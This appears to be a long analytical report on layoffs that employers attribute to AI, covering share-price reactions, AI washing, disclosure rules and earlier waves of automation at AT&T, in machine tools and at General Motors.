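The meta-analysis finds no significant effect from the second day after an announcement onward, and the researchers call the market reaction short-lived. That reading is doubtful if the later figures are returns on those later days. A share that drops 1% on Wednesday and then moves normally is still 1% cheaper the next week than it would otherwise have been. The drop is temporary only if later returns are above normal.

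### AI-attributed layoffs

An AI-attributed layoff is a job cut that the employer says is due to AI. *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* (Clifford, 2025) reports that Goldman Sachs analysts found an average share price fall of 2% at companies that had recently attributed layoffs to benign causes such as automation, and a larger fall at those that cited restructuring. This contrasts with the earlier research, which would suggest a neutral or slightly positive reaction to AI-attributed layoffs because they seem to be clear cases of offensive cuts.

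The analysts suspected that investors did not believe the companies. Compared with others in their industries, the companies announcing layoffs had faster growth in capital spending, debt and interest costs, and slower growth in profits. Investors could have seen these figures and concluded that the companies needed to save money. Alternatively, they may have believed that AI was replacing workers but disliked what the companies were paying for it, which would also fit the rapid growth in capital spending.

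A larger academic study found almost no reaction to AI-related layoffs. Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*, reports that he and his colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh and elsewhere examined hundreds of announcements of AI investments and AI-related layoffs by American public companies over five years. The average return around the layoffs was close to zero, and more than half of the layoffs had returns that were negative or close to zero. Their earlier research found that announcing an AI investment does not consistently raise the share price either.

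An average near zero does not rule out a small effect. If the study included 300 layoffs and their returns varied as much as those in Farber and Hallock's data, the 95% interval would extend about 0.6 percentage points on either side of the average. That would rule out a typical gain of 2%, but a gain of half a point would be hard to detect. Ma's result may differ from Goldman's because Goldman looked only at recent layoffs, or because the two teams chose announcements differently.

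Ma names Block as an exception. Its shares rose by up to 25%, far outside the usual variation, so the news certainly caused the jump. But Block differed from a typical company in two ways that could explain a large gain even if investors were not unusually enthusiastic about AI.

First, Block cut nearly half of its staff. The median layoff in Farber and Hallock's data affected 1.6% of a company's workforce, about a thirtieth of Block's share. If share prices rose in proportion to the size of the cut, a 25% gain for cutting half the workforce would correspond to a gain of about 0.8% for the median layoff, too small to notice in a single case.

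Second, Block's shares had lost 76% of their value over five years, and the same saving is a larger percentage of a smaller company's value. The insurer's $100 million gain from job cuts is 2.5% of its $4 billion market value, but it would be more than 10% if the insurer had first lost 76% of that value. A chief executive who plans to cut 5% of staff at a company with a high share price has little reason to expect a jump like Block's.

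Other large jumps in share price have an obvious second cause. The DevOps Paradox podcast episode *Are Layoffs Really Because of AI?* (2026) recounts that the network equipment maker Cisco announced 4,000 job cuts in May 2026, on the same day as record revenue of $15.8 billion. Its shares rose 16% in after-hours trading. Net income for the quarter was up 35% to $3.4 billion, an increase of about $900 million. Even if each job cost $250,000 a year, the cuts would save only about $250 million a quarter, and Cisco's finance chief told analysts that savings were not the purpose. An event study that counted the 16% rise as a reaction to layoffs would mostly be measuring investors' response to Cisco's sales.

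### Why prices months later are not an event study

Many people took a tally that CNBC published in May 2026 as proof that investors punish layoffs attributed to AI. According to Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026), CNBC tracked 23 companies that had tied layoffs to AI, and on May 15, 13 of them were trading below their price on the day of the announcement. The Taiwanese news site TechNews cited the same tally in *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥？* (2026) and wrote in the headline that investors had long since stopped believing in AI cost cuts.

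The fall in 13 of the 23 companies' shares could easily be due to chance. If each share had an even chance of rising or falling, 13 or more would fall about one time in three. The average fall of about 25% covers only those 13 companies. If the other ten had gained 33% on average, the average change for all 23 would be about zero.

The longer period also adds much more noise. Suppose a company's shares typically move 2% a day for reasons unrelated to the market. These movements have a standard deviation of about 3.5% over three days and about 22% over six months. For the average of 23 companies, the standard error is 0.7 points over three days and 4.7 points over six months, so even a lasting effect of 2% would be indistinguishable from noise over the longer period.

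If the tally measures from the closing price on the day of the announcement, it leaves out the first reaction. A company whose shares jumped 15% that day and slipped 5% over the following months would count as a loser.

Subtracting the market's movement would remove only some of the other influences on share prices. The shares that fell most were those of Fiverr (54%), Nike (about 35%) and Salesforce (about 32%). Nike imports shoes and clothing, so tariffs may have lowered its profits. Fiverr sells the work of freelancers, some of which AI can now do, so better AI models could have given Fiverr a reason to cut staff and investors a reason to sell its shares, even if the layoffs were sensible. Briefs also describes all 23 companies as members of the S&P 500 index, which Fiverr is not, so the list may be more varied than that description suggests.

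### Profits and rehiring afterward

Years after a layoff, profits are a better guide than share prices to whether it helped the company. *Short-term pain for long-term gain?* finds little sign that layoffs help. Between one and two years after cutting jobs, companies were less profitable than those that had not cut jobs (r = −0.10), but after two years the gap was no longer significant. Compared with their own profitability before the cuts, the companies showed no significant change at first but were less profitable two or more years later (r = −0.12).

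These correlations do not show that the layoffs caused the decline. Companies that cut jobs were already less profitable than others two or more years earlier (r = −0.16), and the gap was no wider after the cuts. A company that is losing its market may see profits fall whatever it does, and might have done even worse without the layoffs. Still, four decades of research offer almost no support for justifying a cut by its long-run gains. Outcomes also vary widely around the averages, and the researchers do not claim that every layoff fails.

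The record for AI-attributed cuts is too short for a similar analysis, but there are early signs that some saved less than companies expected. Angelo reported that workforce reductions in the Gartner survey were not correlated with higher returns. *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes companies that have rehired people after AI performed worse than they had hoped. Hiring managers in finance, marketing, law and healthcare told the staffing firm Robert Half that they had hired people to do the same or similar work as the jobs they had cut. Robert Half earns money from hiring, and nobody knows how common such reversals are.

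The best-known examples are also less clear than they seem. In June 2026 Ford said that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers because AI tools for quality control had not worked as well as expected, but the engineers it promoted already worked there. The Swedish payments company Klarna began recruiting customer service staff again in 2025 after relying heavily on a chatbot, and its chief executive admitted that it had gone too far. According to Clifford, he was reversing a hiring freeze, so the new employees were not necessarily people Klarna had laid off.

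Ma proposes that layoffs attributed to AI reduce the productivity they are supposed to increase. Miami Herald's *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions* describes the AI Sentiment Tracker that he and his colleagues built from data such as employees' Glassdoor reviews. They found that employees' comments about AI in these reviews became much more negative after their company announced layoffs due to AI. Companies whose employees thought well of AI also tended to be more productive, whereas managers' optimism about AI in about 10,000 earnings calls had no significant relationship to productivity.

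The first finding is stronger because it comes from comparing the same companies before and after the news. The link to productivity could instead reflect productivity's effect on attitudes, since employees have good reason to like AI where it works well. If Ma is right, though, investors who expect remaining employees to resist AI should value a layoff at less than the wages it saves. This could help explain why the average reaction is near zero even when the savings are real.

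### Why managers may still expect a reward

On this evidence, a chief executive who announces a layoff should expect the share price to change little or fall slightly. Ma nevertheless writes that managers expect both AI investments and job cuts to raise their company's value. They could come to believe this in several ways, some of them reasonable.

A manager with bad news to release compares how the share price would react with and without a layoff announcement. Suppose an insurer loses customers worth 4% of its value. Its shares fall by 4% if it announces only the loss, but by 1.5% if it announces job cuts at the same time. Its chief executive is right to think that investors like the cuts, even though an event study would record a negative reaction. This argument is weaker for healthy companies, which have no bad news to offset.

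Managers also learn from examples, which vary widely. By the late 1990s, slightly more than half of the layoffs in Farber and Hallock's data had positive share-price reactions, although the average was near zero. If a rise and a fall are equally likely, a chief executive who remembers four recent layoffs by competitors has a 31% chance of having seen the shares rise in at least three. The press skews the examples further by reporting a 25% jump at Block more prominently than an unremarkable day at another company. Managers who judge by the cases in the news would overestimate the gains from layoffs, just as readers of business success stories overestimate the chances of success.

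Capelle-Blancard and Couderc also consider whether the belief that investors welcome layoffs could be self-fulfilling. If enough investors think that others welcome layoffs, they will buy when a company announces one, and the price will rise whether or not the layoff saves money. Critics who complain that companies fire people to please shareholders would strengthen the belief by spreading it. Capelle-Blancard and Couderc doubt that such a belief could last, and their results do not support the idea, since a lasting belief of this kind would make the average reaction positive.

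Managers may gain from layoffs even when shareholders do not. Capelle-Blancard and Couderc describe the research as patchy, but cite one study suggesting that layoffs raise managers' pay and another suggesting that layoffs raise managers' risk of losing their jobs.

If managers copy layoffs because they expect investors to approve, they should copy those that investors rewarded with a higher share price and ignore those that investors punished. A firm that fears a competitor's lower costs should respond to both. Comparing the responses could therefore distinguish competition from the other motives, but researchers would first have to subtract the industry's movement from each share price reaction, because good news for the whole industry could raise one firm's share price and change another's staffing plans. The comparison would not separate a wish to please investors from an attempt to learn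 from them, because a manager might also copy a rewarded layoff after taking investors' approval as evidence that AI could do the work.

Investors may not be the only audience for layoff announcements. Clifford quotes a *Fortune* colleague's observation that a smaller workforce had become "a badge of honor" among the heads of Fortune 500 companies. Executives were boasting about this in the same months that Goldman found shares were falling by 2% after layoffs. Those who knew about the falls may have cared more about what other executives thought, or expected their own company to be an exception.

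## How companies explain job cuts they attribute to AI

A company that cuts jobs chooses which reason to give, and outsiders can seldom check it. If the company cites AI, the statement may be accurate, or it may be AI washing, which means presenting a decision or product as driven by AI when AI is not the main driver. Economists have two models of what managers tell investors, and these lead to different conclusions about whether investors should believe such a statement.

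### Signaling and catering

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains how employers can identify able applicants when every applicant claims to be able. A degree can identify them even if the courses teach nothing useful, as long as less able people find it harder to earn. In a signaling model, people believe a message only if it is too hard to fake.

Suppose only one of two insurers has an AI system that can handle claims, and investors would add $150 million to the value of any insurer they believed had one. A press release costs almost nothing, so both insurers would issue one, and sensible investors would ignore it. But investors could believe an insurer that cut 400 claims handlers, because only the insurer with a working system would gain from doing so. As in the earlier example, the cut adds $100 million in value after severance pay. Without a working system, though, the insurer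 would leave claims unhandled and lose customers worth, say, $300 million. Even with the $150 million gain from investors, it would be $50 million worse off, so it would keep its staff.

This does not hold if the second insurer has too many employees. If it hired 400 unnecessary handlers during a boom, it can cut them without losing customers, attribute the cut to AI and gain $250 million. A layoff can therefore be good evidence that a company can manage without those employees, but it is much weaker evidence that AI is the reason.

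In a catering model, investors temporarily overvalue a type of company, and managers make their own company look like that type. Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler argued in *A Catering Theory of Dividends* (2004) that companies start paying dividends when investors overvalue those that pay them, and stop when investors' preferences change. How a company presents itself then depends on the premium investors place on that type, and need not reflect anything about the business.

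The dotcom boom provides an extreme case. Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied 95 companies that changed to an internet-style name between June 1998 and July 1999. Their shares earned an average abnormal return of about 74% over the ten days around the announcement. The gain did not reverse in the period they studied, and it was similar whether a company did most of its business online or almost none.

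A new name can accompany a real change of strategy, but that would not explain why companies with little internet business gained as much as the others. Cooper and a different group of co-authors later found that shares also rose, by about 64% over 60 days, when companies dropped the dotcom label after the crash of 2000. Share prices therefore rose both when companies adopted the label while it was fashionable and when they dropped it afterward, which fits catering much better than signaling.

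The average share price reaction to AI-attributed layoffs is close to zero, so they have no comparable premium. Managers may still expect one after a case like Block's. They may also be comparing the AI explanation with the one they would otherwise have to give, such as falling sales, the explanation investors like least.

### What companies tell different audiences

If managers choose explanations to please their listeners, a company should give different explanations to different audiences. In early 2024 Carol Tomé, the chief executive of UPS, said that technologies including AI had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's history. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers. Fortune (2024) described this as companies showing investors that AI lets them do more with less while trying not to alarm everyone else.

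Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in 2025 that he expected generative AI to shrink the company's corporate workforce over the next few years, according to the New York City Comptroller's *This Report Was Not AI-Generated*. When Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts that October, he told investors that AI was not really behind them yet. Amazon could have expected AI to reduce jobs later and still made these cuts for other reasons, though a reader who sees the forecast and the layoffs in the same year may well connect them.

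According to Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026*, Oracle, the software and cloud computing company, said in its annual report that its use of AI had already led to workforce reductions, and that it had let about 21,000 employees go in a year. A false statement in an annual report can lead to lawsuits, which makes this explanation more credible than a remark on a podcast. But Oracle's sentence about AI includes no number, so it would be true whether AI had replaced 20,000 people or 50.

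### What the Challenger count measures

Most news coverage of AI-attributed layoffs relies on the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas's monthly count of job cuts announced by U.S. employers. Employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November 2026, about 21% of the total, compared with 54,694 in the same months of 2025, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The figure of 112,713 in October headlines covered only the months through July, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

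Challenger records the reason that the employer gives and does not verify it. CME Group (2026) adds that the report draws on layoff data from state labor departments, and warns that it does not separate cuts planned for the near future from later ones. The AI figure also varies enormously from month to month:

| Month in 2026 | Announced cuts | Cuts attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
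| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

The swings in AI-attributed cuts probably come from a few large employers, since AI models did not get worse between May and October. In November, for example, Procter & Gamble (P&G) said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and gave AI as one of its reasons. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counted 16,807 cuts at consumer products companies that month, up from 2,304 a year earlier, and 15,790 in Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters, up from 1,380. P&G's plan probably accounts for most of both increases. If Challenger attributed the whole plan to AI, this one company's target for 2030 could make up more than half of November's AI-attributed cuts.

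The count also doesn't separate additional layoffs from those that would have happened anyway but been explained differently. Technology companies cited AI more than other industries for most of 2026. Their announced cuts through November were only about 25,000 higher than a year earlier, while AI-attributed cuts across all industries rose by about 88,000. Some technology companies may have attributed to AI cuts they would have called restructuring in 2025. Cuts made for other reasons may also have fallen as cuts made because of AI rose.

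### New York's layoff notices

Companies that plan large layoffs in New York must notify the labor department under the state's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act. Since March 2025, the form has included a box for "technological innovation or automation", and an employer that ticks it must name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year or so and none ticked the box, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* puts the number of workers affected at nearly 28,300. The employers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had all discussed adopting AI, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs*. Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026),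 written in December, repeats the first-year result and mentions no later notice that cited AI.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan cited the New York notices as evidence that AI washing is behind claims that AI is replacing software engineers. The contrast is striking, but several innocent explanations could account for much of it.

Many job cuts are too small to trigger New York's requirement to disclose AI-related layoffs. Gutstein and Uddin (2025) explain in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* that a mass layoff counts if it affects 250 full-time employees, or at least 25 who make up a third of the site's staff. An insurer that cut 40 claims handlers at an office of 400 would not have to file. TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) reports that, according to the nurses' union, Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx cut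 12 nursing jobs because of an AI system. Those cuts would not have required a mass-layoff notice either.

Employers may also interpret the question differently. Gutstein and Uddin call the checkbox mandatory, but New York's legislature never wrote it into the WARN Act, and National Law Review notes that employers may doubt whether they have to answer. They may be unsure what counts as automation, or whether to tick the box if AI was only one of several reasons. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), a bill that a state senator introduced in January 2026, would write the disclosure into the law.

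The comparison with Challenger's count also mixes different periods. New York's first year mostly fell in 2025, when employers nationwide attributed only about 5% of announced cuts to AI. If 5% of the 162 employers had cited AI, the chance of finding none would be below 0.1%. But a few large companies account for many of the AI-attributed cuts, so the share of employers citing AI is probably smaller than the share of cuts attributed to it. If 1% of employers cited AI, the chance of finding none would be about 20%. The absence of notices citing AI is therefore weaker evidence of AI washing than it seems, although another year without any would be harder to explain if employers kept attributing cuts to AI at 2026's rate.

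Employers may also leave the box unticked deliberately, because ticking it brings them no benefit and could attract reporters, unions and legislators. If companies exaggerate AI's role to investors, they may also understate it to the state, in which case the true number of job cuts caused by AI would lie between the two counts.

### Cuts made before the technology is ready

A company can also honestly attribute a layoff to AI before AI has replaced anyone. Davenport and Srinivasan surveyed about 1,000 executives in December 2025 for their study of layoffs based on AI's potential. In the survey, 39% said their organizations had made small or moderate headcount cuts in anticipation of AI, and 21% said they had made large ones. Another 29% were hiring fewer people than usual for the same reason. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI already in use.

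These executives would have had a reason to mention AI to investors and a reason to leave New York's box empty, since no technology had yet taken over the work. Their answers also suggest that many AI-attributed cuts rest on forecasts. Whether that is sensible depends on how a company cuts. Suppose an insurer with 1,000 claims handlers expects to need 100 fewer in a year, and 120 normally leave each year. By replacing only 20 of them, it can reach its target without paying severance, and it can resume hiring if the system falls short. An insurer that dismisses 100 handlers at once pays severance, loses their work before the system is ready and may have to hire replacements if it fails.

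Anticipatory cuts also leave the most room for imitation, because executives' forecasts draw on the press and on what other companies have announced.

### Where displacement shows in labor data

Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor data company Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the labor data did not support accounts of AI replacing workers on a large scale. In November 2026 American employers unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs, but unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

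However, these totals cannot show that individual companies are wrong to attribute cuts to AI. Employers attributed about 13,000 cuts a month to AI in 2026, less than 1% of the roughly 1.7 million monthly layoffs and discharges the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted in 2025. Even if all these attributions were true, the cuts would barely change the national figures.

A survey of firms in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's region suggests that AI has so far affected hiring more than layoffs. Very few of the firms reported layoffs due to AI, though some had scaled back hiring, according to Liberty Street Economics, the bank's research blog. The firms expected both effects to grow.

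Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, used 34.8 million job postings to study hiring at 1,784 listed American companies. They measured each company's exposure to AI agents by how closely its share price moved with weekly growth in the use of agents on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many AI models. A company one standard deviation more exposed than average had 2.11% lower growth in job postings over the next six months and 3.20% lower over nine months.

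A further test used each company's exposure from just before September 2025, when Anthropic released a much more capable version of its coding agent, Claude Code. Before the release, growth in job postings did not differ between more and less exposed companies. Afterward, posting growth over six months was 4.73% lower for each additional standard deviation of exposure. The decline was concentrated in junior jobs, while the estimates for senior jobs were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

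This is good evidence that something connected with agents reduced hiring, but not that agents were doing the work. Exposure comes from investors' beliefs, and an exposed company might stop hiring junior staff because its executives share those beliefs or have seen competitors stop hiring them. Still, Borri and colleagues found that more exposed companies later mentioned AI agents more often in securities filings and earnings calls, so what companies tell investors about AI appears to be related to their business.

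### Cuts that companies reversed or kept

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying a new voice bot had reduced calls to staff by about 2,000 a week. The employees' union took the case to Australia's workplace tribunal, arguing that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologized, acknowledged that the jobs were not redundant and let the employees keep them.

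The bank may have believed its own figures, since a bot can take over thousands of calls while the total number of calls grows. The error came to light within weeks because union members answered the phones and the union could complain to a tribunal. Few layoffs get that kind of check, so the known reversals probably understate how often companies misjudge what AI can do. But a reversal makes a better story than a system that keeps working, which biases press coverage toward failures.

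Klarna's use of AI in customer service was a less clear failure than its reputation suggests, although the company resumed recruiting service staff in 2025. In February 2024 it announced that its chatbot had handled two thirds of customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In November 2025, months after recruiting resumed, it put the figure at 853 agents and its savings at $60 million. If those figures are right, Klarna cut human service too far but was correct that AI could do most of the work. However, the company sold shares to the public in September 2025 and had good reason to present its use of AI favorably.

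IBM does not appear to have reversed its cuts. In 2023 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said the company would pause hiring for back-office jobs that AI might take over. Two years later he told the *Wall Street Journal* that AI agents had replaced the work of a couple of hundred human resources employees, while IBM's total employment had risen because it had hired more programmers and salespeople. IBM sells such agents, so the claim also promotes its products. But the company specified which work AI took over, and its account fits labor data suggesting that AI has affected certain jobs with little change in total employment.

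The AI explanation is often at least partly true, probably more often for routine office and service work. Insurance may be a current example. Blumenfeld counted 5,711 announced job cuts at insurers in November 2026, the most in any month on record, and Allstate cited AI as a factor in its cuts. The previous record was 5,459 in November 2008, during the financial crisis. Unemployment was 4% in November 2026, so a recession is an unlikely explanation, though insurers may have copied one another.

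Companies also have reasons to hide AI's role in job cuts. Customers and employees often dislike layoffs attributed to AI, and UPS's spokesperson played down the connection. An employer that replaces departing staff with software does not have to announce anything. The Challenger count can therefore miss jobs lost to AI, but AI washing can also inflate it, and nobody knows which error is larger.

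### What disclosure rules and securities law could settle

New state laws will lead to more employer statements about AI's role in layoffs. Connecticut has required layoff notices to address AI since October 2026, Giella reports. California's governor signed a law in September that will require employers to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, starting in July 2027. The state will publish a summary every quarter. The law does not change the size thresholds or penalties for layoff notices, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), so small cuts and unfilled vacancies will still be missing from the disclosures.

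New York's legislature has passed a bill that would require some companies to report how AI affects their workforce. The New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) describes yearly reports in which publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees would count the workers AI displaced, the jobs it created and the positions they left unfilled because of it. In late August, the bill's supporters were still urging the governor to sign it.

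Employers' answers will depend on what they risk by giving them. Another New York proposal would give workers displaced by AI a 90-day transition period, with continued wages or retraining, and would fine employers up to $10,000 a day for willful violations. Under such a law, an employer that could blame the economy would have a strong reason to do so. But the proposal would also require employers to describe the tasks they plan to automate and name the system's supplier. Those details would be harder to fake than a ticked box, because inspectors could ask whether the system exists and employees could say who does the tasks now.

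Companies that exaggerate their AI's abilities to investors can violate securities law. In January 2025, the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission settled a case against Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for human order-takers, but most orders still required human help. That April, federal prosecutors charged the founder of the shopping app Nate with fraud. They alleged that he told investors the app automated purchases when contractors in the Philippines completed nearly all of them by hand.

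Both cases depended on how much of the work people were still doing, which investigators could check. A chief executive's statement that AI has replaced 400 claims handlers could be checked in the same way, because the insurer's records would show whether software now settles the claims. A statement that AI will let the company work with fewer people is a forecast, which is much harder to prove false. Regulators and shareholders would also have to show that the statement mattered to investors. That would be difficult for most layoffs attributed to AI, since share prices hardly move in response, and easier for a case like Block's.

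The disclosure laws could make such cases easier to bring. Once California requires employers to disclose layoffs caused by AI, a company that has attributed job cuts to AI in an earnings call will have to repeat the claim to the state or omit it. If it omits the claim, shareholders will have a document that contradicts what the company told them.

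## What drove adoption in earlier automation waves

Companies' statements about AI and layoffs are hard to check while the technology is new. For earlier machines, historians have read the companies' records and economists have measured the results. A different motive stands out in each of four American cases: internal costs at the telephone company AT&T, pressure from a powerful customer in machine tools, a rival's success in car making, and management fashion in office work.

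### Telephone switching at AT&T

In a manual telephone exchange, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1889, Almon Strowger invented a machine that could do this. AT&T, which ran most of the American network, did not install its first dial telephones until 1919, and it replaced its last local operators in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used the company's archives to find out why the switch took so long.

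AT&T had few competitors to fear, but it could learn from other telephone companies. Small independent firms adopted Strowger's switch early, especially for rural exchanges that struggled to offer manual service around the clock. In 1904 AT&T's engineers studied independent installations in five cities. Its own trials in the early 1900s brought neither significant savings nor better service, so it kept its operators. From 1907 it tested automatic equipment almost continuously. By 1917 the machines matched operators for speed and accuracy, and AT&T began advising its regional companies to install them in large cities. Its engineers expected to need 70 to 80% fewer operators.

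Automating telephone exchanges took more than an automatic switch. Operators also timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who had the wrong number. Dial service required new telephones, new directories, rewired exchanges and customers who knew how to dial. Callers in big cities asked for an exchange by name, which they could not dial until AT&T assigned letters to the numbers on the dial.

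Feigenbaum and Gross built a model to show why such links delay automation. Suppose an automatic switch saves 3 cents a call in operators' time but adds 4 cents of billing work, because the clerks relied on the operators' tickets. The company will not install the switch alone, even if it is free. It will install the switch only with a new billing system, and only if the two together save enough to pay for the whole change.

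Once AT&T had solved these problems, the size of each city largely determined when it got dial service. An exchange with n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, so one with 45,000 subscribers has about a billion, roughly 500 times as many as one with 2,000. Manual service therefore became much harder to run as a city grew. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least begun converting to dial, compared with 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of the rest. The threshold model would predict that larger cities converted first. Dial service covered 32% of AT&T's system by 1930 and 60% by 1940. Local labor shortages don't seem to have mattered, because cities converted no earlier where more young women, AT&T's main recruits, already had jobs.

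AT&T's monopoly may also have slowed it down, though Feigenbaum and Gross doubt this because regulators let the company raise its prices to cover new equipment, which made machinery more attractive than labor. They add that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its exchanges, and Australia from 1912 to 1991. But state-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so we cannot tell from these cases how fast competing companies would have automated.

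While AT&T waited to adopt mechanical switching, service in large cities got worse and its payroll grew quickly. But the towns that converted late benefited from a routine that AT&T had already tested elsewhere. In cities of up to 100,000 people, conversion cut the number of operators by nearly half. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that young women who entered the labor market later were as likely to have jobs as before, because clerical and service work grew. But operators who were already working at the time were more likely to be in lower-paid work or out of work ten years later.

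### Numerically controlled machine tools

In the 1940s, skilled machinists guided metal-cutting machine tools by hand. In 1946 and 1947, General Electric developed a system that recorded a machinist's movements and repeated them. The method that prevailed was numerical control, which converts a mathematical description of the part into commands for the machine. According to notes on the historian David Noble's essay *Social Choice in Machine Design*, the U.S. Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked on numerical control from 1949 to 1959, and the military spent $62 million on development alone. Numerically controlled machines performed poorly at first and cost too much for small firms.

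In *Forces of Production*, Noble argues that other ways of automating machine tools were as promising as numerical control, but that managers and the military rejected them because they left skilled workers in control of production. If he is right, some firms adopted numerical control to move decisions from the shop floor to the office, a motive that has little to do with imitation or cost.

The Air Force paid for numerical control and pressed its suppliers to adopt it. At the end of the 1950s, the technology was still concentrated in aircraft, engine and machine tool factories, all of which relied on government money, and it had not brought the industrial revolution its enthusiasts expected. Coercive pressure should produce this pattern, in which the most dependent firms adopt first and the others hardly react.

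These early adopters would have been poor models for an ordinary machine shop. Suppose a machine costs $200,000 and saves $100,000 over its life. A contractor that pays a fifth of the price gains $60,000, while a shop that copies it and pays the full price loses $100,000. The shop could avoid this mistake by asking who had paid for the contractor's machine.

In a letter to *The New York Review of Books*, a machine shop owner in Ann Arbor, Michigan, objected that Noble had studied the wrong firms. He wrote that aerospace plants, where programmers and machinists did separate jobs, had fewer than 10% of the installed machines. Numerical control, he argued, was mainly a tool for small shops, where it had the opposite of a deskilling effect. The journalist James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, called it "a mixture of the masterful and the overstated" in his exchange with Kuttner. He admired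 the history but doubted that automation almost inevitably oppresses and deskills workers.

The shop owner gave no source for his 10%, but he and Noble could both be right about different periods. Computer-controlled machine tools spread widely from the 1970s, long after the Air Force's program. By then, the tool makers had reorganized into clusters, some serving carmakers' automation and others the aerospace industry's need for precision (Scranton 2009). In Japan in the 1970s, wages rose several times as fast as the price of machine tools, which gave factories a reason to buy them without pressure from a military customer.

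The later machines were clearly worth buying. Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022) found in *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* that industries more exposed to them between 1970 and 2010 raised their labor productivity and employed fewer production workers. The small shops that did not buy the early machines in the 1950s avoided a bad investment and could buy better ones twenty years later.

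### General Motors and the robot boom

General Motors (GM) lost $763 million in 1980, only the second annual loss in its history, as Japanese carmakers were taking its customers. Armstrong and Shah, in *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots*, write that GM's chief executive, Roger Smith, returned from a visit to a Toyota factory convinced that the company had to automate to compete. In 1982 GM announced a "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan, with 4,000 robots.

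Other American managers shared Smith's view of Toyota's success. In *The Reckoning*, Halberstam recalls that in the early 1980s it was fashionable among them to credit Japan's better quality to its lead in robots. But he also reports that a researcher named Shaiken thought the Japanese had pulled ahead through manufacturing skill, when their technology was worse than America's.

GM soon had evidence for Shaiken's view from one of its own plants. In 1984 it formed a joint venture with Toyota, NUMMI, in a California factory that GM had closed two years earlier. The plant had been one of GM's least productive, with absenteeism often above 20%. Toyota's managers hired mostly its former workers and, according to the University of Texas student project *Failure Reasons*, did not turn it into a high-tech factory. They put workers in teams and gave them more power to stop the assembly line. *Management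 Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (Helper and Henderson, 2014) reports that NUMMI reached about the same productivity and quality as Toyota's plants in Japan.

GM's own newest factory did badly. According to the University of Texas' *GM's Plants*, the Hamtramck plant in Detroit opened in 1985, cost $500 million, and had 260 robots and 50 automatic vehicles for moving parts. IndustryWeek's *It Came From Japan* describes robots that painted each other and one that smashed the windshields it was supposed to install. In 1991 the plant's manager told the magazine that simply removing unproved technology had improved production.

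How much GM spent on automation is less certain than the stories suggest. Helper and Henderson put its spending on acquisitions and automation from 1980 to 1985 at more than $45 billion, which exceeded the combined market value of Toyota and Honda. Lean Blog's *GM Spent $90 Billion on Automation* (2016) gives twice that for the 1980s and 1990s. Robots can account for only a small part of either figure. Los Angeles Times' *GM Venture Now No. 1 in Robotics* reported in 1985 that GM expected to have about 10,000 robots installed or on order by the end of that year, and that a welding robot cost between $70,000 and $120,000. At those prices, 10,000 robots would have cost about $1 billion. The rest went to acquisitions, buildings and other equipment, so the $45 billion is not the amount GM wasted on robots.

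#### The rise and fall of orders

The boom in robot sales was short. The robot makers' trade association recorded these shipments in the United States, according to Chicago Fed's *Robots* (1987):

| Year | Robots shipped | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 3,060 | $194 million |
| 1984 | 5,137 | $333 million |
| 1985 | 6,209 | $443 million |
| 1986 | 6,219 | $441 million |

Other counts show a peak in 1984 or a sharp fall in 1986, but in all of them growth had stopped by 1986. In 1987 the industry expected sales to drop by another 30%. Tech Monitor reported that GM had made up 40% of the market. To cause a 30% drop on its own, GM would have had to cancel three quarters of its purchases.

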